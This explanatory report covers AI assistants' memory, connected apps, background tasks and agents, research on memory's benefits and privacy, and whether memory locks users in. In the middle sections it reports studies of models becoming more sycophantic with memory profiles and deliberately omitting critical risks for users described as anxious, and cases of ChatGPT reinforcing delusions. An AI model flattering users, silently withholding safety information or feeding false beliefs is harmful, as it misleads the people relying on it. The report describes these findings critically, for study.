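Users who decline Personal Intelligence may be asked again. In Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*, the reviewer Brady Snyder reports seeing the invitation several times on different devices in the weeks after launch, with the choices "Get started" and "Not now". Snyder also found that "Not now" left Gemini's memory of past chats on, because that has a separate setting. This is one subscriber's experience during a launch month, so it doesn't show how often Google asks other people.

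People who had connected apps to Gemini before January 2026 kept those connections, but with limited features. If they began setting up Personal Intelligence, Google turned the old connections off and asked them to choose again which apps to connect.

To remove a fact from Gemini, a user has to delete the chats that contain it and disconnect the app it came from. Deleting the original email may take days to affect Gemini's answers.

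### Tasks that run while the user is away

ChatGPT can also run tasks later, without the user present. It can send a reminder once, summarise the news each morning, or check a mailbox until a parcel arrives. In June 2026, OpenAI added a page for managing these tasks and a type of task that reports only when something changes, according to Tarre's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT scheduled tasks with new hub* (2026). AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Tasks* (2026) reports that on August 25 OpenAI extended tasks to free users and added tasks that start when something happens in Gmail, Slack or the code-hosting service GitHub.

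Users have to create most tasks themselves, and their plan limits how many can be active at once. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, Free and Go users can have three active tasks, Plus users five, Business and Edu users ten, and Pro and Enterprise users 15. Free users' tasks can run at most once a day. Tasks triggered by events need a Plus plan or higher and can run up to 720 times a day in total.

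These limits cap the number of tasks but not how long each one lasts. A one-off task finishes after it runs, and a monitoring task stops when its condition is met, such as a parcel arriving. A recurring task can continue indefinitely. OpenAI's example, a reminder about a mother's birthday, is set to "Never end", which suits a birthday better than a daily search through someone's email.

ChatGPT may also pause a task that is inactive or needs approval for an action. Deleting a task's chat only pauses the task, so the user can still resume it. Disconnecting Gmail stops tasks from monitoring that mailbox. But if the user has shared a task, other people's copies keep running under their own accounts.

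Agents that work for hours at a time use the same tools. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on July 9, 2026, and has since withdrawn its earlier ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes ChatGPT Work updating documents from new Slack and Teams messages while the user is away, then sharing important changes with the user's team. Collab365's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work agent for multi-hour projects* reports that Anthropic extended Claude Cowork to the web and mobile two days before ChatGPT Work launched.

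In April 2026, OpenAI introduced workspace agents that teams can share, which run in the cloud, use connected apps and remember what they have learned (*Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), an agent keeps a separate memory for each user in ChatGPT and for each channel in Slack.

A workspace agent's access can be broader than its memory. Its builder can require each colleague to sign in with their own account or give the agent one shared connection. In Slack, the agent must use the shared connection because it can't pause for each person to sign in. If the builder connects their own mailbox, colleagues may be able to read or send mail through it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* therefore recommends a service account, which belongs to no individual. By default, the agent asks before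 changing anything in a connected app, but the builder can turn off some of these requests.

### What employers can restrict

ChatGPT Business has apps on by default. New Enterprise and Edu workspaces start with a selected set on, and apps that OpenAI adds later are generally off until an administrator approves them. "On" usually means employees can connect an app, but each must still sign in before ChatGPT can read their account.

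OpenAI lets administrators block an app, limit which email domains employees can connect, and give ChatGPT read-only access to an app. Enterprise and Edu customers can also set access by job role, and some can exclude particular shared drives or emails with a confidentiality label. Workspace agents were off by default for Enterprise customers at launch. In Enterprise, Edu and healthcare workspaces, administrators must enable event-triggered tasks before anyone can create one.

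Some of these restrictions apply only to new connections or actions. An Enterprise customer can ask OpenAI to stop employees connecting their work accounts to a personal ChatGPT account, but existing connections stay in place. If an administrator blocks new actions in an app, earlier ones remain available. The controls cover who can connect, what ChatGPT can do and when it must ask permission, but not how long a connection lasts.

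### Access after the first consent

Unlike memory, standing access to other accounts has not become a default. One reason is that OpenAI can start using a person's old chats by changing its own software, but it can't open their Gmail until they sign in with Google. Google faced no such barrier with Gemini and still left the connections off by default, so caution or concern about users' reactions probably matters too.

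Once the user agrees, however, these features stay on by default, and the user has to remember to turn them off. Connections renew automatically, Personal Intelligence applies to each new chat, and a recurring task can run for years.

At work, some employees may not even get to decide whether to connect an app. Anthropic supports a method called auto-connect, in which an organisation's identity system authenticates employees and connects them to an app without a consent screen. In a limited beta, an organisation can also enter one key that Claude uses for every member. That connection can access everything the shared key can access, whereas an ordinary Claude connector can access only what the individual employee is allowed to see.

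Agreeing to connect an account can also start a background task that the user never asked for. When someone connects a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature, OpenAI may create a task that sends them a weekly update. OpenAI may also add the task for existing users of the feature, with a single notification, and leave it up to them to pause or delete it.

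## Does memory make assistants more useful, and do users ask for it?

Vendors say they keep this information because it makes their assistants more helpful. ChatGPT has clearly become better at remembering what users tell it, but it is less clear that people prefer the resulting answers. Researchers have also examined some of the notes ChatGPT saved about its users, and found that it saved most of them without being asked.

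### What OpenAI's tests measure

When OpenAI introduced its new memory system in June 2026, it published scores from three tests of its own. The tests compared the memory paying subscribers had in 2024 (saved notes), in 2025 (saved notes plus an early form of dreaming, or background profile-building), and in 2026 (the latest form of dreaming).

The first test measures factual recall. ChatGPT receives a question that it can answer well only if it knows a fact about the user, such as which camera they own, and gets credit for using that fact correctly. Its score rose from 67.9% with the 2025 system to 82.8% with the 2026 one, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* (2026).

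The second test measures whether ChatGPT follows preferences. If a user has mentioned being vegetarian and later asks for help planning meals, the suggestions should be vegetarian. The third uses questions whose correct answers change over time, such as when a user whose trip abroad has ended asks for takeaway food. Neowin reports that, between the same two systems, the preference score rose from 55.3% to 71.3% and accuracy on the time-dependent questions rose from 52.2% to 75.1%.

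The time test showed the largest gain of the three over that year, which makes sense because the old saved notes never updated themselves. But the 2026 system seems to fail about a sixth of the recall questions, a quarter of the time-sensitive ones and more than a quarter of the preference ones, so ChatGPT may not always remember a user's dietary restriction.

These tests consist of questions that call for memory, so they can't measure how often memory helps in ordinary use. They also don't measure whether ChatGPT leaves out a remembered fact when it is irrelevant, or whether users finish their work sooner or make better decisions. OpenAI doesn't say how many questions it used, or whether the underlying model stayed the same from year to year. A better model could raise the scores even if the memory system didn't change.

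Independent benchmarks such as LongMemEval, LoCoMo and PersonaMem have a similar limit. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) argues that they mainly test whether a model can recover information from past conversations, and that a model can do this perfectly but still use the information badly. Some newer benchmarks test for bad use directly. PersistBench checks whether facts from one part of a person's life leak into conversations about another, and OP-Bench tests for irrelevant or repetitive personalization.

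### When people judge the answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also reports a controlled comparison in which 87 people judged answers written with and without their own memories. Each participant built a profile by running a prompt in their ChatGPT account and adding events from the past month. The researchers then took recent questions from the participant's history, and a model answered each one twice, once using nine relevant memories and once using none. Participants saw the two answers side by side and chose the one they would rather receive.

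The researchers varied how strongly they told the model to use the memories. The conservative instruction allowed a memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer, the ordinary one allowed it where relevant, and the aggressive one encouraged the model to personalise whenever possible. The table's rows for individual models show results under the ordinary instruction.

| Condition | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
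|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative instruction | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary instruction | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive instruction | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |

Overall, memory made little difference to whether people liked an answer, and pushing the model to use it made the results worse. The differences between models were larger. People preferred answers that used memory when GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 5 wrote them, but rejected Gemini's personalised answers by almost two to one. The value of a memory probably depends a lot on whether the model uses it at the right times.

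These preferences are noisy. When ten participants repeated their judgments three days later, they favoured the same answer only 68% of the time. The researchers also showed people the pairs in which memory had changed the answer most, so the typical effect in daily use, good or bad, is probably smaller.

More importantly, the study excluded questions that depended on earlier context. Memory should help most with those questions, and OpenAI's recall test consists of them. For example, an assistant can't recommend a flash for "my underwater photography setup" without knowing what the setup is. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, because memory can be essential for a question that refers to the past but add little, or even hinder the assistant, when the question makes sense by itself.

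Developers often use a language model to judge answers because it is cheaper than asking people. The study also found that such a judge, given the user's memories and both answers, predicted the user's choice correctly 59.6% of the time and picked the personalised answer substantially more often than people did. A developer who tuned an assistant to score well with this kind of judge could make it more personal than its users want.

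Comparing finished answers also doesn't measure the effort that memory saves. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States who used assistants regularly or had cut back. Seven were glad when an assistant remembered information about their disability or body, because they no longer had to repeat it. One blind participant was about to start paying for ChatGPT and didn't want to keep reminding it that they couldn't see. Taheri and colleagues argue that memory is an accessibility feature, not just a convenience, for people who type slowly or are tired of explaining themselves.

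Memory also lets an assistant bring up something the user wouldn't have thought to mention. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a traveller who asked ChatGPT which vaccinations to get. A nurse had suggested four, and ChatGPT suggested a fifth because of lab results the traveller had uploaded earlier. The nurse agreed. This is a single anecdote, but it shows a benefit that neither a recall score nor a preference vote would capture.

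### Facts in the wrong place

The people Taheri and colleagues interviewed also described assistants using memories where they weren't relevant. One had told an assistant that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning. From then on, whenever it suggested a glass of water before bed, it added a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver would be there. The participant gave up correcting it and now scrolls past the line. Another was planning a trip and kept getting recommendations for the same wheelchair-taxi company.

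Sometimes the remembered fact was about somebody else. A participant who did research for clients found that an assistant had listed the clients' workplaces as the participant's own. In another case, a user who kept a separate persona for nutrition advice asked where to have dinner with a friend, and the assistant objected that the restaurant didn't fit their diet.

Storing a fact also did not ensure that the assistant would act on it. Five of the 12 said an assistant had ignored a physical limitation they had told it about. One, who has muscular dystrophy and uses a power wheelchair, mentioned feeling unwell, and the assistant advised getting up and taking a walk.

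Users can see these mistakes, but *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examines a problem they are likely to miss, where a stored preference for short answers removes information they need. Adding one line about this preference cut the median length of Gemini's answers from 482 words to 38. Across the models tested, answers influenced by the preference were 14 percentage points more likely to leave out a critical item. The gap fell to 3 points between answers of the same length, so most of it came from the shorter length.

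Some models also withheld information deliberately. When the memory described the user as anxious, in 61% to 78% of cases the reasoning that DeepSeek's model wrote before answering included a decision to leave something out because of who the user was. With a neutral memory, the figure was 1%. Gemini did this in 37% to 46% of cases, and two of the other models hardly ever did. A person who once asked for a short reply or admitted to being nervous may not have meant for the assistant to omit a serious risk from a later answer. The problem seems fairly easy to reduce. When the researchers added a one-line instruction telling models to disclose what they had left out, the models silently omitted critical items in only 2% to 8% of cases.

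### Agreement and delusion

Another worry is that an assistant that knows its user will tend towards sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* with 38 students at American colleges, who each sent a chatbot an average of about 90 messages over two weeks.

Jain and colleagues used each student's conversations to produce a short memory profile. They then gave several models ten stories adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum's users had decided that the person was in the wrong. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong.

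Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic answers 30% of the time when it had no information about the user, and a memory profile was associated with an increase of 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4, which started at 36%, and 16 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, which started at 73%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with a profile.

The full conversations had a much smaller effect than the profile on Gemini, Claude and GPT-4.1 Mini, raising agreement by 12, 2 and 4 points. If knowledge of the user were the main cause, the full conversations should have had at least as much effect as a profile summarising them. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, may matter more than the profile's contents. Even long conversations unrelated to the user raised agreement in some models.

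This result doesn't directly apply to today's products, because Jain and colleagues couldn't test the memory built into commercial assistants and used a simple method of their own instead. The five models they tested are also now old. The result for GPT-5.1, the newest of the five, suggests that a model can use a profile without becoming more flattering.

The same study looked at political slant. Two models explained policy topics with and without access to a participant's conversations, and participants rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Access made no significant difference on average. But when a model had inferred a participant's politics very accurately, its explanations moved a quarter to half a point closer to that person's views on a four-point scale. This modest shift gives some support to the concern in CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information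 You See* (2026) that memory could shield people from facts they would rather not hear, though Jain and colleagues didn't test memory profiles on this task.

One claim is that memory across chats can feed delusions. Jain and colleagues cite two reported cases as reasons to study sycophancy. In one, a ChatGPT user became convinced over a 300-hour conversation that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. In the other, ChatGPT told a psychiatric patient that he could jump from a 19-storey building and fly if he believed hard enough.

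Neither case shows that cross-session memory was to blame. A 300-hour conversation contains plenty of context by itself, and a flattering model could encourage a false belief with memory switched off. Memory could plausibly make things worse, because a new chat without it gives the user something like a second opinion, while a model that starts from a profile may treat the false belief as an established fact. But no study seems to have compared delusional conversations with memory on and off, so the link remains a hypothesis.

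### Who decides what to remember

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* is the main source for the claim that ChatGPT usually saves memories without being asked. It analysed 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT histories that 80 people had obtained under European privacy law and donated. For each entry, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "note that", "save" or "forget". Only 84 messages contained one, so the researchers counted the other 96% of entries as initiated by ChatGPT.

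A keyword search will miss some requests, such as "from now on, call me Sam", which clearly asks the assistant to remember a name but might not include any of the listed words. The participants were also fairly heavy users, with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The study covers the older system of saved notes. The newer system doesn't depend on requests, so the distinction between requested and unrequested memories matters less.

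The 96% figure is a share of entries, but 25 of the 65 participants who had any memories had asked for at least one change to them. A sizeable minority therefore knew about the feature and used it deliberately, although ChatGPT wrote far more notes than they requested.

The memory entries were mostly faithful to what people had typed. A language model that compared them with each user's full history rated 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. When one participant asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT made the reasonable guess that they liked Nirvana and recorded it. Psychological information appeared in 52% of entries, but most of it was less intrusive than that term suggests. Nearly three quarters of those entries recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, and 14% recorded an emotion. Still, 35% of participants had health information in memory, even though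 OpenAI had said it was steering ChatGPT away from saving such details unless asked.

In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) studied health information on a larger scale, using 179,057 conversations donated by 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with 7,051 records of memory updates. They searched for user requests in several languages, allowing for misspellings, and found that ChatGPT had made 95% of the updates without being asked.

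A language model classified 41% of the memory records as containing health disclosures, but that number is probably misleading. The same model scored 82% of all the records as posing no privacy risk, so more than half of the supposed health disclosures must have posed none. Most of them were details such as age, sex or occupation, which Zaman and Hoque count as health disclosures when someone gives them as background to a medical question. The share of records with a high or extreme risk was 3.6%, almost exactly the same as in the conversations.

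Zaman and Hoque's stronger point is that memory can turn a passing remark into a lasting description of the user. In one of their examples, with details altered for privacy, a question about current symptoms became a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". The cough may clear up in a week, but the note stays until someone removes it. People who mention a symptom to get advice that day may not expect the assistant to keep it.

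In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella counted 12,112 memories from 766 users and found that people had explicitly requested only 0.6% of them. These users are apparently the same donors that Zaman and Hoque studied, so the finding isn't independent confirmation. The share ranges from 0.6% to almost 5% depending on what counts as a request, but requests are rare under any of these definitions.

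Garimella judged about 65% of the memories to be mundane, such as a preference for bullet points or the name of a coding project. The exceptions included medication lists with exact doses, and a database username and password that a student had pasted in while doing homework. More than a quarter of the users had memories that identified other people, such as children, former partners and colleagues, who had no say in whether ChatGPT stored information about them.

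Users may want memories they didn't ask for. A person who mentions a nut allergy may be glad that the assistant noted it, and would find it tedious to approve every entry. The audits show who initiated the saving of a memory, but researchers have to ask users to find out whether they object to it.

### How people react

Chen, Molina and colleagues interviewed 20 ChatGPT users for *AI Never Forgets* (2026). The users saw ChatGPT's memory as more detailed and less forgetful than a person's, and thought being remembered could help build a relationship with the assistant. But most were unpleasantly surprised when they learned what ChatGPT had remembered about them. They wanted memory to be easier to see and control.

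Some people want an assistant to use a fact once and then drop it. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) draws on 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. The researchers sorted these into 15 kinds of information, including some that privacy laws and company policies don't usually single out, such as accounts of emotionally vulnerable experiences. Many such disclosures are necessary at the time for the assistant to give good advice. The study recruited only people who had already wanted something forgotten, so it can't show how common the experience is.

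Taheri and colleagues asked more directly about forgetting. The interviewer proposed various combinations of three options: choosing whether the assistant remembers each message, having separate personas with separate memories, and setting a period after which memories expire. One participant was enthusiastic about expiry and wanted different time limits for different categories, so that the assistant could forget a project once it was finished. They also suggested that companies keep data for no more than a year.

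One participant wanted the assistant to remember everything, provided nobody else could get into the account. Another preferred not to be remembered at all. A third didn't mind it knowing about skin problems but might want it to forget questions about gynaecological health. Of the eight who discussed making a choice about memory for each message, four rejected the idea. One of them explained that nobody can know in advance when a fact will become relevant, which is also a problem for expiry dates.

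Twelve interviews are too few to establish how many people want memory that expires. The interviewer also raised the idea, so participants who liked it might not have asked for it themselves. The interviews do suggest that a single rule, whether keeping everything or erasing it after 30 days, would suit some of these people badly.

### Leaving memory on

The obvious way to tell whether people want memory is to count how many turn it off, but no major vendor appears to publish that figure. The available evidence is a poor substitute. Zaman and Hoque found that 291 of 1,057 users (28%) had no memory entries, and suggest that some of them may have disabled the feature. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, 15 of 80 users had none.

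Neither figure measures the share of users who turned memory off. A person with memory on might have no entries because ChatGPT never saved anything. Someone who turned memory off after ChatGPT had saved several entries would still count among the users with entries.

Even a reliable opt-out rate would be hard to interpret, because people can't reject a feature they don't know about. One person interviewed by Taheri and colleagues learned during the session that assistants have memory. Another had memory on but had never looked at what it contained, and a third complained that the controls were several clicks deep. People also seem to be unaware of a different default. According to PPC Land (2026), most of the 1,944 American adults surveyed by the search company DuckDuckGo didn't know that the majority of chatbot services train on conversations unless told not to. DuckDuckGo promotes itself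 on privacy and has an interest in this result, but the result is still a reason not to assume that people who leave a setting unchanged have chosen it.

Better evidence that users want memory comes from those who go to some trouble to get it. They ask the assistant to save something, write their needs into its standing instructions, or pay for a version that remembers more. Others go to similar trouble to avoid it. One participant in Taheri and colleagues' study used ChatGPT without an account so that it couldn't build a profile of them, and had to explain their disability again in every session.

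Many people probably fall between these groups. One participant in the same study kept memory on and liked the feeling that ChatGPT knew them better, but also thought that "starting off with a fresh AI every time is good". They said they would never use a control over what it saves, because they don't notice when it saves something. This person would count as a satisfied user in an opt-out rate, but they might have been just as content to leave memory off if that had been the default.

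## Does memory keep customers, and do vendors build it for that reason?

Someone who has spent two years telling ChatGPT about their work, diet and family has to start again if they move to Gemini. That loss may make them more likely to stay, so OpenAI may have a reason to offer memory besides its usefulness. Many investors and journalists assume memory works this way, with more confidence than the evidence supports.

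### The cost of starting over

A switching cost is what a customer loses in time, money or quality by moving to a rival. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) draws on work by the economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer on how these costs weaken competition and entrench established firms. If leaving is hard, a firm can charge a little more, or improve its product a little less, without losing customers. The same reasoning predicts that firms will make generous offers to new customers, because rivals will struggle to win them away later.

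Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user would need 180 minutes to give a new assistant the information the old one has stored, and that the new assistant would then save them 2 minutes a day. The user would make up that time after 90 days. If an import tool cut the 180 minutes to 20, they would make it up after 10 days.

| Time the new assistant saves each day | Days to break even without an import tool (180 minutes lost) | Days to break even with one (20 minutes lost) |
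|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 180 | 20 |
| 2 minutes | 90 | 10 |
| 5 minutes | 36 | 4 |

A vendor might care about re-teaching time because it affects how much the vendor can charge. If the user valued an hour at $20, the 180 minutes would be worth $60. If the two assistants were equally good, the old vendor could then charge up to $5 a month more than its rival for a year before leaving saved the user anything. With the import tool, that margin falls to about 56 cents a month. The re-teaching time can also grow with use. If a second year of conversations added another 180 minutes, the 90 days would become 180.

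Real users don't know in advance how much time a new assistant will save them, and they have to spend the 180 minutes first, so they may stay even when switching would save them time overall. Some losses are also hard to count in minutes. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that leaving is psychologically hard when someone has told an assistant about their relationship struggles and ways of coping.

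On the other hand, users might not miss much of what an assistant has stored, and they can switch gradually. Zou, who works for the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43% deliberately used different ones for different tasks. Someone who uses a new assistant only for coding doesn't need to tell it about their family.

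### What vendors say about their motives

Vendors usually announce memory features as a way to make assistants more useful. OpenAI's account of dreaming describes future conversations that "start from shared context rather than from scratch" and doesn't mention keeping customers. In an April 2025 post reproduced in TechRadar's *OpenAI just upgraded memory for ChatGPT* (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was excited about "ai systems that get to know you over your life". That August, he told reporters that "People want memory", according to Newsio (2025).

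Altman has been more open about the business in interviews. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, he guessed that in five years a site with a billion daily users would be worth more than the best model. He expected most models to become commodities, but thought one lasting advantage would be a personal AI that had got to know its user over the years and that people could use to sign in to other companies' services. He agreed with the interviewer that users would carry their memory and preferences with them, and added that the sign-in would be optional. If that happened, someone who used the sign-in and then left OpenAI would lose it, along with the memory and preferences it carried, as well as the chatbot, though Altman didn't present this as the aim.

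In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), Altman described a service that remembers the context of a user's entire life, including their conversations and emails, and works across all their other services.

In BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), an interviewer asked Nick Turley, who leads the ChatGPT product, to divide 100 points among the company's measures of success. He gave them all to long-term retention, meaning how many users still come back weeks or months after they start. He reasoned that people who return after three months must be getting their problems solved. In *Nick Turley*, an August 2025 episode of Lenny's Podcast, he also said that OpenAI had no incentive to make people spend longer in the product. The company therefore openly wants to keep its users, but Turley presents retention as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

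Google has come closest to describing a barrier to switching in an announcement, but that barrier helped its competitors. In *Make the switch*, Sanglaji (2026) introduced Gemini's import tools by acknowledging that starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting".

### What investors and journalists infer

The claim that memory is a way to lock people in comes mostly from outside the companies. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Seven Big Thoughts on OpenAI's Strategy & Future*, reports that Altman described "infinite, perfect memory" and believes people will invest in an assistant and then stick with it. Kantrowitz, not Altman, concluded that leaving ChatGPT could become extremely hard and that memory was a potential moat, an advantage rivals can't easily copy. The host of the Limitless Podcast also called memory the most valuable moat in AI, while introducing the two people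 who lead OpenAI's work on it.

The investor Tunguz compares memory to airline reward programmes, which give people a reason to stay even when a competitor is better. *The Memory Wars* (2025) goes further and argues that lock-in makes switching feel like a "cognitive amputation". Both arguments about what memory could do are plausible, but neither source measures how many people stay because of it.

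For business customers, analysts emphasise lock-in through integration rather than memory. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes argues that Anthropic must become so embedded in its clients' work that leaving would be almost impossible. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) makes a similar point about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which clients have built into their software pipelines and compliance systems. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, whereas switching costs last longer. A company that has built its processes around Claude would face most of these costs even if Claude remembered nothing about its employees.

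### Do people stay because of memory?

The most direct claim that memory improves retention comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's Turley told BG2Pod that search and personalisation had "materially moved the way that people come back to the product". On Lenny's Podcast, he attributed roughly a third of ChatGPT's retention gains to better models, a third to new capabilities such as search and memory, and a third to ordinary product work, but gave no figure for memory alone. The host had heard that about 90% of users were still using ChatGPT after one month and 80% after six, but Turley wouldn't confirm those numbers.

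Memory's effect on retention is hard to isolate because ChatGPT changed in other ways at the same time. OpenAI let people use ChatGPT without logging in, which also lets them use it without building up a profile, and Turley called this change a "huge hit". Turley said that giving free users a better model had improved retention too. Some people leave ChatGPT and return months later, which Turley attributes to the time it takes to learn what to delegate to an AI. People could learn that with or without memory.

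Academic studies that followed people using assistants with memory don't settle the question either. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), participants used a companion agent for 14 days and didn't use it more or less often as time went on. Their opening messages became about 3.4% shorter each day, while their average helpfulness rating rose slightly, from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. The study links engagement mainly to people becoming familiar with how the agent responds, and memory to how personal the agent felt.

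*MemUse* (2026) lasted four months, and its users averaged 46.8 sessions each. Over time, they went from 13.4 sessions a month to 10.3 but wrote more in each. The researchers see this as deepening engagement, but the study had a target of about 2,000 words a month, so some participants may simply have reached it in fewer sittings. The researchers rotated each person through all the memory conditions at random. This works well for comparing answers, but it can't show whether people with memory are less likely to quit, because nobody had only one version.

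*Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory* (2025) reports a five-day pilot of a chatbot with persistent memory in which many participants dropped out early. The pilot was small, so it is weak evidence about memory in general, but it does show that memory doesn't guarantee that people stay.

This evidence doesn't show that memory causes people to stay. A convincing test would randomly give some new users memory and others none, then count how many in each group came back after three months. OpenAI could also learn something from its own launches, for example by comparing free users in the United States with those in Europe, who had to opt in to memory of recent chats. No major vendor appears to have published either kind of comparison.

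Market share data give some reason to doubt that the lock-in is strong. PPC Land cites Similarweb data in which ChatGPT's share of visits to AI websites fell from 86.6% to 64.6% during 2025, while Gemini's rose from 5.3% to 22%. That was the year ChatGPT began using people's whole chat histories. But ChatGPT still grew from about 700 million weekly users in August 2025 to 900 million by March 2026, so much of the change in share could have come from new users choosing Gemini or existing users adding it.

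Zou surveyed people about why they used their main assistant. People who mainly used Gemini gave switching costs a score of 2.9, the lowest of any platform's users, yet they were also the least likely to spread their tasks across several assistants. People can therefore stay with one product without feeling trapped by it. Zou didn't separate memory from other switching costs. Zou also notes that the survey can't show how much of people's choice comes from habit and how much from finding the right tool for a task.

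### Import tools and the lock-in account

In March 2026, two of ChatGPT's competitors released tools to make switching easier. Anthropic's came on March 2, and Google's followed on March 26. Both work by getting the old assistant to write out what it knows:

1. The user copies a prompt that the new vendor has written.
2. They paste it into their old assistant, which replies with a list or summary of what it remembers about them.
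3. They paste the reply into the new assistant, which saves the details to its own memory.

Google also lets people upload a ZIP file of their full chat history, then search and continue those chats in Gemini. At launch, Google excluded business accounts, users under 18, and everyone in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland.

The transfer can be incomplete. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes importing as experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. The old assistant may also leave things out of its reply. Because the tools cover only memories and chats, the user still has to reconnect their mailbox and set up any scheduled tasks again. The 20 minutes in the illustration above could therefore be too low for someone who relies heavily on connected apps.

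These tools suggest that Google and Anthropic believe memory keeps people with their rivals, since the companies would otherwise have had little reason to build them. In Zou's survey, ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users, compared with 25% for Gemini and 7% for Claude, so both companies had more to gain than to lose from easier switching. The theory also predicts that a challenger will often help customers switch.

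But people were already moving to Claude before the import tool existed. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted to "hang on to new consumers" after several days of unprecedented demand. MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users* reported that Claude was already the top free iPhone app and noted the company's recent dispute with the US government. The prospect of starting from scratch evidently didn't stop people from trying Claude, though downloading it doesn't mean they abandoned ChatGPT.

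Bloomberg's wording also suggests that Anthropic wanted to keep the users its import tool helped bring in. On the day it released the tool, Anthropic made Claude's memory available to free users, which could help keep them. This motive is the reporters' account, though it fits the timing.

Anthropic also lets users export their memories from Claude and explains how to do it. They can open the list in settings or ask Claude to write it out word for word, then paste it into another assistant. This suggests that locking users in is probably not the company's only aim.

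Moving a memory to a new assistant doesn't remove it from the old one. Anthropic's instructions have no step for deleting the original, so both companies then hold the profile. If the user from the earlier example moved from ChatGPT to Claude and then to Gemini, all three might have a note about their knee operation, and the user would have to delete it from each. A full chat history contains far more than a list of memories, and PPC Land points out that Google didn't explain in its announcement how long it keeps the uploaded archive.

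Competition can therefore weaken lock-in while making more information persist. A vendor that lets people import their memories needs somewhere to store them, which gives it another reason to offer memory to everyone. In the UK, Google introduced import tools and default memory on the same day.

Importing memories gives users an unusual chance to choose what a new assistant remembers about them. Anthropic provides a prompt that users can give their old assistant to list everything it has stored or learned about them, with dates where possible, and suggests that they leave out sensitive information. Users could remove anything they don't want from the list before importing it, but they would still have to go back to the old assistant to delete what it had stored.

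Future agents may make these transfers almost effortless. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that lock-in consisting only of the work of moving data disappears once an agent can do that work. Companies would then have to keep customers by offering something that can't be exported. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) proposes that users collect their own data from different platforms and let an agent use it to personalise services for them. It acknowledges that exporting data takes effort and that, for now, this approach could leave a single AI provider holding all of the collected data. In the long term, it favours doing most of the processing on the user's own device.

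### Advertising, training data and agents

Memory could also make advertising more valuable. In the Stratechery interview, the interviewer told Altman that people reveal so much to a chatbot that even crude ads would be well targeted. Altman replied that OpenAI had a great subscription business and that "I kind of just don't like ads that much". Within a year, OpenAI decided to show ads to free ChatGPT users. In IBM's *When AI remembers everything*, Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University, makes a similar comparison to Facebook and Google, arguing that companies want this data because better predictions make their models more valuable.

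But advertising can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI began testing memory about two years before ChatGPT had ads. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads, then gave memory to free users a month later. Stellar Moments' *ChatGPT's Next Act* (2026), a summary of Turley's BG2Pod interview, reports that when Gemini gained ground, OpenAI paused its work on ads to improve ChatGPT, including its personalisation. In that case, OpenAI treated personalisation as a way to compete.

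Training data is a weaker reason to build memory, because a vendor can train on a conversation without making it available to the user's next one. Memory can still increase training data indirectly, since people who find an assistant more useful may use it more. *The Memory Wars* calls this a "data flywheel".

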